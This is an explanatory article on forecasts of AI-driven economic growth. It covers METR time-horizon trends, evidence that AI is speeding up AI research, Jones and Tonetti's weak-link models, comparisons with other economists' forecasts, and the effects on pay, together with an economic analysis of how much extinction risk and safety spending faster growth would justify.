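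The doubling time seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

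Equal steps on the chart also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier progress was easier than it looked, but today's horizons are well beyond that range.

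A bigger problem for growth forecasts is that much work has no answer a program can check. METR therefore also asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train AI partly by rewarding correct answers, which is hard when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

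Results from real work are uneven too. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, agents would finish it unaided about 20% of the time. A person would have to step in the rest of the time and would therefore be a weak link.

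Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares this kind of company data with forecasts based on METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also finds that the gap with OpenAI's data is widening, because the company's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If both had doubled every 3.6 months, the 33-fold gap would have stayed constant, and real work would have trailed the forecasts by about 18 months.

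### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If leading a task counted as automating it, Claude would have taken over about a quarter of the human-led work in six months, while machines in "Past Automation and Future AI" take over 1.7% of human tasks in a year. But people still supervised Claude's work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

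METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers an outside check, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the central finding is that Anthropic's AI capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent a further speed-up.

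METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They now expect AI to replace even the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

This is evidence against a low elasticity of substitution. If researchers' labor and computing power each account for half the cost of AI research, then at an elasticity of 0.3, even infinitely productive labor could make research only 1.35 times as fast, the same ceiling as in the bakery with unlimited dough. At 0.5, the ceiling is 2. METR's central estimate therefore suggests an elasticity above 0.3 in AI research, although the bottom of its range does not.

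Jones and Tonetti could answer that this is an elasticity between labor and capital, which they expect to be higher than the elasticity between tasks. The 50% cost share is also only an illustration. Labor's share may well be smaller at a company that spends heavily on chips, which would lower the ceiling and increase the conflict with the evidence.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a similar conclusion. Because growth in computing power hadn't accelerated, a twofold speed-up from more research labor rules out the strongest bottleneck views. But Davidson still thinks computing power could plausibly become a bottleneck later, and that an explosion may or may not happen. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

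Bottlenecks can also arise within a researcher's job. Thomas Kwa considers a case where AI speeds up coding but other work is a strict bottleneck. If that other work takes up half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can at most double output.

Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI is helping its own progress. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the lab saw no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview covered by The News International on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI's help has only offset growing difficulty elsewhere, or if things changed in the weeks between them.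 The October statement deserves more weight because it cites measurements.

### Would the whole economy's automation rate rise?

All this evidence comes from software and AI research, which employ a small fraction of workers. The model's automation rate covers every task people still do, including nursing and plumbing. Fast progress at AI companies can raise that rate only if the resulting AI spreads to those other tasks.

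Still, doubling the rate would require little extra automation at first. People do about 19 of every 100 tasks in private business. Machines have historically taken over 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year, which would be about a third of one task in the first year. A rate of 3.4% would raise that to about two thirds. Given what AI can already do in programming, it could plausibly automate the extra third of a task.

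A faster rate is harder to sustain. Suppose that half of the 19 tasks can be done on a computer, that AI automates 10% of the remaining computer tasks each year, and that machines take over the physical tasks at the historical rate of 1.7%. The overall automation rate starts at 5.9%, more than three times the historical rate. As the computer tasks run out, it falls to 4.1% after ten years, 2.9% after 20 and 2.3% after 30. Rapid progress on one group of tasks could therefore look, for decades, like a permanent rise in the automation rate, even if the automation of physical work never sped up.

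A rate that stayed high would change the forecast completely. Jones and Tonetti's approximation is

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

The 3% is how fast research spending has to grow to keep ideas growing at 1% a year, so it stays the same when the automation rate changes.

| Automation rate | Φ | Years until infinite income |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (slow case) | 0.98 | no explosion |
| 2.5% | 1.36 | 140 |
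| 3.4% (doubled) | 1.79 | 64 |
| 4.0% (fast case) | 2.07 | 47 |
| 5.1% (tripled) | 2.60 | 31 |
| 9.3% | 4.60 | 14 |

*March 2026 inputs, σ = 0.3. The last column uses the rough formula 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth), with initial growth of 2%.*

The threshold for explosive growth is about 1.75%, barely above the historical rate, so doubling the historical rate would put the economy far above the threshold, though the explosion would still be decades away. In the model, a lasting doubling requires machines to improve about 8 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6 points, and would also raise initial growth to about 3.6%. By the rough formula, infinite income would then be about 35 years away, but that formula gave too early a date for the fast case.

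With the σ of 0.2 from the summer revision, doubling the automation rate gives a Φ of 1.58, still well above 1. The result is less secure if ChatGPT's estimate of past automation is too high. If the true historical rate was only 0.85%, doubling it would only return the economy to the slow case.

The last row of the table covers the blogger's forecast that growth will rise from 2% in 2027 to 30% in 2040. Under the simplified equation, machines would have to take over about 9.3% of the remaining human tasks each year for that to happen, between five and six times the historical rate. AI may already be automating programming that fast, but automation would have to be as fast in hospitals, in schools and on building sites, where there is little sign of it so far.

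## How do other economists' growth forecasts compare?

Goldman Sachs and the investment manager ARK Invest both give a figure of 7%, but over different periods. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could make the world economy 7% larger over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. ARK considers growth of 7% *every* year plausible, which would double the economy in a decade. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, compares ARK's figure with about 0.1 points of extra growth a year from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu and more than 20% growth a year from the think tank Epoch AI. Cunningham's (2025) compendium of such forecasts lists Acemoglu's figure as 0.07 points.

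The newer forecasts are nearly as far apart. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work out three possible paths to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, written for the Anthropic Institute. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports simulations by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* explains how the think tank arrived at its 20% figure.

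| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Growth | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 10 years | under 0.1 points added a year | AI affects few tasks and saves little on each |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | 10 years | about 0.7 points added a year | AI affects more tasks and saves more |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | about 10 years | 1.5 points added to labor productivity growth | Most firms adopt generative AI |
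| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | March 2026 | 2075 | 2.5% | Machines improve at their historical pace |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | March 2026 | 2040 | nearly 10% | All machines improve the way computers did |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 10–15 years | 4–5% | Bottlenecks and slow adoption hold back very capable AI |
| Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | 2030 | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% | AI does 4%, 12% or 30% of today's human work |
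| Fernández-Villaverde | October 2026 | after an automation shock | 2.2% or 11.7% | Saving stays fixed, or rises with the return on capital |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | when AI does 30% of tasks | may exceed 20% | Investment in computing quickly turns into automation |

### Why are the 2024 estimates so low?

Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by the savings on the affected work. If bookkeeping makes up 5% of a bakery's costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper, the bakery's productivity rises by 1%. This rule, called Hulten's theorem, holds for small changes whatever the elasticity of substitution, σ. So Acemoglu's forecast is low because he expects AI to affect few tasks in ten years, with modest savings on each, not because of weak links.

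Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did the same kind of calculation with more optimistic inputs and got a growth estimate about ten times as high. The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about how widely AI can be used and how useful it is, and better data can settle which assumptions are right.

Some later forecasts are also near the bottom of the range. Moneywise describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas scenario in which AI raises growth from 1.9% to 2.1%, worth about $2,900 a year to each American by 2050. In the Anthropic Institute's lowest scenario, AI raises TFP by 0.7% by 2030, about what Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year would add up to over a decade.

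### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues estimate the share of 2024's human work that AI will do by 2030. They multiply the share of tasks that AI can affect by how often people use AI for them. In mid-2026 they put these at 14% and 10%, so AI was doing about 1.4% of human work.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
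| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

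Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. The company's own economists get double-digit growth only in their "extreme" scenario, which uses their most aggressive inputs. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the paper neither contradicts Amodei nor gives any reason to think such growth is more likely. When they surveyed 10,980 American adults and fed the median answers into the model, the result was close to the "substantial" scenario.

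Charles Jones is a co-author, but this model differs from the one in "Past Automation and Future AI". It sets σ at 0.5 and leaves out further improvement in tasks that machines already did before 2024, which is the main source of growth in Jones and Tonetti's account. It also leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why the scenarios stop at 2030.

Research contributes almost nothing either. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI, because a larger research budget takes decades to raise the stock much. However, the scenarios take improvements in AI itself as given, so any effect of AI speeding up AI research is already included in the assumed gains on each task.

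### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas fully expect AI's capabilities to explode, but they think economic growth will fall far short of an explosion. They suggest 4% to 5% a year as a reasonable baseline, though they stress that it isn't a forecast. They recommend choosing a future income first and working backward to the growth rate. For example, making Americans twice as rich in 15 years would require annual growth of 4.7%, and making them ten times as rich would require 16.6%.

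They concede that standard theory doesn't rule out a growth explosion, and that even a textbook model produces one with ordinary-looking numbers. But they argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once.

The first is **fast automation across the whole economy**. This is about how soon the weak links disappear, or the automation rate in Jones and Tonetti's terms. Software alone can't satisfy this condition.

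The second is **continued high spending on whatever AI automates**, which is what the weak-link argument is about. Suppose automated goods make up 20% of spending and everything else grows by 2% a year. For GDP to grow by 10%, output of the automated goods must grow by 42%. At a σ of 0.3, their share of spending would then fall to about 10% within a year, and GDP growth would drop to about 6% even if their output kept growing by 42%. Moll and Imas suggest that spending could shift to messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational" goods, where customers want a person, among other things. Conversable Economist gives land as an example of an input that AI can't create.

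Their third assumption is that **someone buys the output and firms invest to produce it**. A task can be fully automated and still add little to GDP if nobody can afford more of its output, so this limit is separate from weak links. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, points out that the people who depend on jobs for their income are also the customers. The growth forecasts he read were all positive, and he found no discussion of a collapse in demand in the papers behind them. The Anthropic Institute's model can't produce such a collapse because it leaves out how falling demand can cause further falls in demand.

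The fourth is that **AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy economic value**. Such attacks are also a separate risk, but weak links would make them more damaging, since an attack on one essential service can stop work that depends on it.

Finally, **AI has to automate research and make technology grow explosively**. Weak links matter here too, since laboratories have bottlenecks of their own.

If the five assumptions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 17%. They probably aren't independent, because AI good enough to automate most work quickly would also be better at research, so the true chance would be higher.

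It also isn't clear that all five assumptions are necessary. The extreme scenario reaches 15.4% growth with hardly any contribution from general research, by moving a great deal of work to AI in a few years. Sustaining double-digit growth for decades may require explosive technology growth, but a burst of several years could happen without it. The first three assumptions seem much harder to avoid.

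### The bet

Moll has bet $40,000 on this view, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level recorded a year or more earlier. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound after a recession doesn't count. The two sides also agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

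The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. At 4 to 1, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%, so somebody could sensibly take that side while thinking explosive growth probably won't happen. But the odds only roughly reflect what the bettors believe, because a dollar is worth less to people once everyone has become much richer.

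The bet also sets a higher threshold for growth than the article does. If growth were 12% a year from 2029 to 2033, Moll and Imas would be wrong about double digits, but Moll would still win the bet. He would narrowly lose under the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, where growth per person is about 16% when expressed as an ordinary annual percentage.

### Who pays for the machines?

Fernández-Villaverde's two results assume the same path of technology but different saving behavior. Growth reaches 11.7% in a simulation where households choose their saving optimally, but is only 2.2% if saving stays at 23%, the model's benchmark for the United States in 2025. The figures circulated in October through an excerpt on the blog Marginal Revolution and probably come from his paper *Saving for the Machines* (2026), which the NBER issued on 2 November.

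Saving matters this much because automation raises output only if somebody builds the machines. As a simplified example, suppose that growth comes entirely from adding capital, that each dollar of capital always produces the same output, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. If saving 23% of income gives growth of 2.2%, then growth of 11.7% requires saving about 53% of income.

According to EconoTimes, saving rises in the model mainly because automation shifts income toward capital. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) credits the economist Nicholas Kaldor's 1955 work with the idea that the split between wages and profits affects saving. If people save more out of profits than out of wages, a higher capital share funds more machines, which can raise the capital share further.

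Returns also have to rise a long way. When the automation shock arrives in the simulation, the inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year bonds jumps from 5.1% to 13.6%. The actual yield on comparable US Treasury bonds was 2.77% on the day the excerpt appeared. Investors evidently weren't pricing in anything like this shock, though they may be wrong, and the model's yield was well above the actual one even before the shock. The assumption of "optimal" saving is also demanding, because many households live paycheck to paycheck and can't save more however high the return.

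Korinek and colleagues avoid modeling these decisions by assuming that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price. They acknowledge that this is more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They justify the assumption by pointing out that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

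The extreme scenario depends heavily on this assumption. From their figures for capital, GDP and depreciation, we calculate that gross investment would have to average about three quarters of GDP between mid-2026 and 2030, compared with about a quarter without AI. Foreign investors could pay for part of it, and falling chip prices could lower the cost, but the investment boom would still be unprecedented in the United States. The substantial scenario requires investment of a little under 40% of GDP, which is still very high.

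Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports a smaller effect from a model based on AI firms' announced plans, which would raise GDP by about 5 percentage points by 2030 in the moderate case. Higher estimates depend on further productivity booms, and even the moderate estimate requires strong assumptions about market power and how quickly firms can adjust.

### The case for an explosion

Epoch AI's best-known argument is that if digital workers earn more than they cost to run, an economy can spend its extra income on more of them, which earn more income in turn. Its *Explosive Growth from AI* explains how this could make the effective workforce grow at double-digit rates. It also warns that nobody knows how much computing power it would take to replace a human worker, or how much robot hardware would add to the cost. Heavy demand could also raise chip prices.

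The think tank turned the argument into a simulation called GATE. The model, described in *GATE* (2025), connects investment in computing and better algorithms to the number of tasks AI can automate, then calculates output, consumption and further investment. Users can change the assumptions on a website. With the default settings, growth may pass 20% when AI does 30% of economically useful tasks, while growth above 30% requires AI to do roughly 50% to 70% of them.

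Epoch AI's researchers were surprised at how quickly and reliably explosive growth appeared in their model runs. That reliability is reassuring only if the runs vary the assumptions that critics dispute, such as the step from thinking to physical work. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* notes that forecasts of explosive growth tend to contain little about this step. The usual answer is that millions of AI researchers would solve robotics, but this works only if progress in robotics is limited by intelligence rather than by real-world experiments.

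Oded Galor, an economist who studies growth over the whole of human history, treats the move from "human-bound" to autonomous AI-driven innovation as a change on the scale of the great transitions of the past. His NBER working paper, *The Third Great Transition* (Galor 2026), was issued a week after Jones and Tonetti's. Autonomy also matters in Jones and Tonetti's slow case, where growth explodes only if the scenario ends without human work.

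### What do the forecasters actually disagree about?

Coey attributes the divide between economists and AI optimists largely to weak links. That seems right for the long run, because σ helps determine whether growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model, but σ matters surprisingly little for the next few years.

We can check this by solving the Anthropic Institute's equations for the extreme scenario, leaving out unemployment and the small gain from research. At a σ of 0.5, AI raises GDP in 2030 by about 43%. At 0.2, the value in Jones and Tonetti's summer revision, the gain is still about 41%. AI only slightly more than doubles productivity on each task in this scenario, so the automated tasks don't get far enough ahead of the others for those others to limit output much, and displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. But if the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly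 to its price, the gain falls from 43% to 29%. Over this horizon, investment therefore matters more than σ for whether growth reaches double digits.

The speed of automation matters most. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over an average of 8% to 9% of the remaining human work each year between mid-2026 and 2030, about five times the historical rate of 1.7%. At the historical rate, machines would need about 21 years to take over 30% of today's human tasks. Spread over that period, the resulting 32% gain in GDP would add only 1.3 percentage points a year to growth.

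The models' forecasts are closer when they assume similar speeds of automation. In the substantial scenario, AI takes over about 2.4% of human work a year. Adding the ordinary automation already behind the 2% trend brings the total to about 4%, close to the rate in Jones and Tonetti's fast case. The scenario's 5.4% growth in 2030 is also within the range for the fast case's first decade. The match is rough because one model weights tasks by pay and the other counts them equally. GATE and the extreme scenario use different equations, but both produce growth well above 10% when AI does about 30% of the work.

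Some of the remaining disagreement is only about dates. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so they could accept an explosion late this century without changing their claims about the next 15 years. Epoch AI's 20% refers to a stage of automation rather than a date, so a decade of ordinary growth would count against it only if AI had already taken over a large part of the economy's work.

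## What would slow growth mean for pay and for AI risk?

Average income can grow while many people's pay falls, so we can't infer from a growth forecast alone whether workers gain. In a weak-link economy, automation can raise pay for the tasks people still do, because scarce inputs earn high returns.

We can treat the bakery with σ = 0.5 as a whole economy. At first, ten people mix dough and ten bake, and each earns $100 a day. Then machines take over the mixing and do ten times as much of it. As before, this raises total output by 82% and baking's share of income to 91%. Each of the ten bakers now earns $331 a day for the same work, while the ten former mixers earn nothing. If the mixers learn to bake equally well, all twenty people earn $278 a day, so the original bakers lose part of their gain.

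However, pay depends on total output as well as on share of income. At a σ of 2, baking's share would fall to 24%, but output would grow so much that each of the ten original bakers would still earn about $208.

In a June podcast interview that McDowell (2026) introduces, Jones gives the example of radiologists. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training them because AI would outperform them within five years. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that a job is a bundle of tasks, so if AI handles the easy scans, radiologists can spend their time on the hard ones. In his May slides, Jones says that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages but automating all of them lowers wages, with Uber drivers as his example. The radiologists' case fits the theory, but growing demand for scans or a shortage of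 trained doctors could also explain their pay.

### Labor's share in the long run

The three long-run cases in Jones and Tonetti's March draft lead to completely different labor shares:

| Work that people eventually do | Labor's share of income | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of tasks, forever | Rises to 100% | Rises about thirtyfold, then grows slowly |
| A share of tasks that shrinks toward zero | Settles at about 64% | Grows as fast as income per person |
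| No essential tasks | Falls to zero | Keeps rising, but much more slowly than income |

*The column on pay follows from the model's equations.*

Pay rises thirtyfold because income grows 18-fold when all workers move into the last 3% of tasks, and labor's share of that income rises from 58% to 100%.

In the last row, a share of zero doesn't mean pay of zero, because people can still find work if they accept a wage low enough to compete with machines. In the model, that wage eventually grows about as fast as people improve at their tasks, while the income of machine owners explodes. But the model leaves out land and energy. If machine owners bid up the price of both, workers might be able to afford less housing and heating than before.

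Jones isn't very worried about inequality as long as even the poorest people become better off. He notes that Steve Jobs became very rich from the iPhone, but everyone else got iPhones. But if labor earned almost nothing relative to capital, people without savings would depend on governments to share the gains.

### Who loses along the way?

Nobody becomes unemployed in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, because everyone earns the same wage and moves to a new task immediately. Jones says in the interview that, in reality, people who lose the job they are best at have to take their second-best job, which on average pays less.

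The move out of farming shows how large a shift in jobs an economy can absorb. More than 80% of US workers were in agriculture 200 years ago, and 2% or 3% are today. The share fell by an average of about 1.7% a year, which happens to match the automation rate that Jones and Tonetti use for private business. Unemployment didn't rise over the long run, but many families had a generation or more to leave the farm.

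How much the same rate of automation hurts workers today depends on how it is spread across occupations. If machines take over 1.7% of human work in a year and the change affects everyone equally, each person has about 40 minutes of a 40-hour week to spend on something else. If the change is concentrated in a few occupations, such as programming, it eliminates 1.7 million whole jobs for every 100 million workers, even if the economy as a whole grows slowly.

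Past technology affected some groups much more than others. Computers reduced middle-skill work, according to Quartz (2026), and Liu and colleagues found that twentieth-century technology favored educated workers. AI may instead favor occupations with lower pay and less education, as it does in a model by Liu and Papanikolaou (2025).

The evidence so far on AI's labor market effects is inconclusive, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, and even clear results from today would be weak evidence about the effects of much more capable AI. Faster growth could make the disruption worse. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) points out that the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario combines 15.4% growth with 12% unemployment overall and 18% among cognitive workers.

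Economic experts and the public also disagree about what to do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts strongly favor targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Retraining helps most if plenty of well-paid human tasks remain, and it would do little if machines take over every task.

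### Slow growth doesn't mean slow AI

Jones and Tonetti forecast GDP, and AI can improve enormously without raising GDP much. In the essay that 冷眸 translates, Jones reports that AI's time horizon on software tasks grew from about 9 seconds in 2020 to 12 hours by mid-2026, a 4,800-fold increase. Income growing at 2% a year rises by 13% over six years.

Many experts seem to distinguish between how fast AI will progress and how much it will affect the economy. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than on how fast AI will progress. Moll and Imas make the same distinction in their forecast of 4% to 5% growth.

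Jones at first found the slow simulations reassuring. He thought that if weak links delayed powerful AI's effects by 20 or 30 years, we would have that long to prepare for its dangers. He has since changed his mind, and said in June that he was probably more worried than he had been a year earlier.

Jones changed his mind because large benefits require improving nearly every weak link, but breaking a single one can do great harm. In "AI and Our Economic Future", he argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. For example, a bad actor could use an AI model with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. By the time of such an attack, the model might have raised GDP by less than 1%.

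### Can backups protect a weak link?

The production function supports Jones's asymmetry, but it also shows how much a partial backup helps. Suppose a task that makes up 1% of costs suddenly loses some of its output, and no people or machines can move to help:

| Output of the failing task, compared with normal | Fall in total output |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 25% | 27% |
| 10% | 68% |

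*Calculated with σ = 0.2.*

A backup that can handle half of the normal load would reduce the loss of output from 68% to 3%. Fast repair would also help, because a failure that cuts output by 68% removes about 1.3% of a year's output if it lasts one week and about 11% if it lasts two months.

Jones and Tonetti's model allows for backups, because several procedures can perform the same task as perfect substitutes. The economy then loses the task only if all the procedures fail together. That could happen if they run on the same software, since an attacker could use one flaw to disable them all.

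Jones imagines an attacker who sets the balances at a financial institution to zero. Customers couldn't pay rent and firms couldn't pay suppliers, so the damage would spread well beyond the bank. But a bank with separate, protected copies of its records could restore the balances. The attack might then disrupt payments for a few days rather than wipe out everyone's savings.

A break-in at a virology laboratory poses a different risk because it could release a dangerous virus. The economy could easily manage without any one laboratory's output, but an outbreak can continue long after the laboratory is secure again, and no backup can bring back people who have died. The weak link here is containment, since one badly protected laboratory can endanger everyone, however careful the others are.

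Weak links could slow attackers too. Jones acknowledges that someone trying to cause an outbreak might need a laboratory as well as an AI model, and AI advice is of limited use to a person who can't do the physical work. A cyberattack takes place mostly on computers, so AI could remove the attacker's weak links much sooner. Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws, but they have to protect every important system, while an attacker may need to breach only one. Cyberattacks therefore give the strongest support to the argument that harm could come soon, although the argument that we couldn't undo the harm is strongest for biology.

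### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones had already studied the trade-off between growth and human extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). He considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption, so using the AI is initially worthwhile if the growth rate is more than six times the annual risk. With 10% growth, a 1% risk meets that condition, but at a 2% risk we should never start using the AI.

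The optimal time to keep using the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a parameter called γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. The optimal time is then 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for 55 times as much consumption. At γ = 2, well-being approaches a limit as income grows, and the optimal time is only four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

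Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking for a permanent benefit. His formula can be used for slower growth too:

| What AI brings | Largest acceptable risk | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% growth instead of 2% | 0.8% | 26% |
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 29% |
| Infinite income immediately | 7.1% | 30% |

*With γ = 2. The first row is calculated from Jones's formula, and the others are his own results.*

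If AI brings no health benefits, slow growth justifies very little risk. Even the 0.8% risk is too high in Jones and Tonetti's slow case, where growth takes until 2075 to reach 2.5%. But if AI doubles life expectancy, the speed of growth hardly matters, because longer lives offset the risk of death directly, while extra income adds less and less to well-being.

The figures in the last column are high partly because Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would justify more caution. He also assumes that AI could halve the death rate, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

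### How much should we spend on safety?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

The right amount to spend also depends on how much spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in the other third, where the risk was very small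 or spending did little to reduce it.

These results are based only on the value of safety to people alive today, so valuing future generations would raise them. But nobody knows how much each dollar spent would reduce the risk, and Jones chose the ranges for his simulations rather than estimating them. The average amount across many possible worlds also isn't necessarily the best amount to spend when we don't know which one we live in.

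In his May slides, Jones argued for a much smaller figure, saying that $100 billion, or a third of 1% of US GDP, is easy to justify. He also raised the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for it, two months before he joined Anthropic. Slow growth barely weakens the case for spending, because the main example uses today's value of life and counts no benefits from AI.

### What does a delay cost?

If AI's benefits arrive slowly, delaying them costs less income. In the March slow case, growth in 2050 is 2.2%, so receiving every gain from AI a year later would lower 2050 income by only about 0.2%. In the fast case, the same delay would lower 2040 income by about 7%.

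We can use Jones's model to ask how much safer AI would have to become during a one-year delay to make the delay worthwhile. With γ = 2, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by:

- about 0.03 percentage points if AI would raise growth from 2% to 2.5%
- about 0.2 points if AI would raise growth to 10%
- about 0.5 points if AI would halve the death rate without affecting growth

Health is therefore the strongest argument against delay. Conversable Economist also suggests that healthier lives could matter more than AI's effect on GDP. If the death rate is 1% a year, halving it would save one person in 200 every year. But new treatments also need trials, factories and doctors. If those are the weak links in medicine, pausing AI development for a year might delay treatments by much less than a year.

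Waiting is useful only if it makes AI safer. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk falls, but that the risk may reach a point where it can't fall any further. A pause by one company might achieve little if its competitors continue, and he points out that AI companies don't bear all the risk they create.

A pause also doesn't have to stop people from using existing AI. If companies stopped training more capable models for a year, other firms could still use current ones to automate more tasks. The loss of income would then be smaller than if all the gains from AI arrived a year late.
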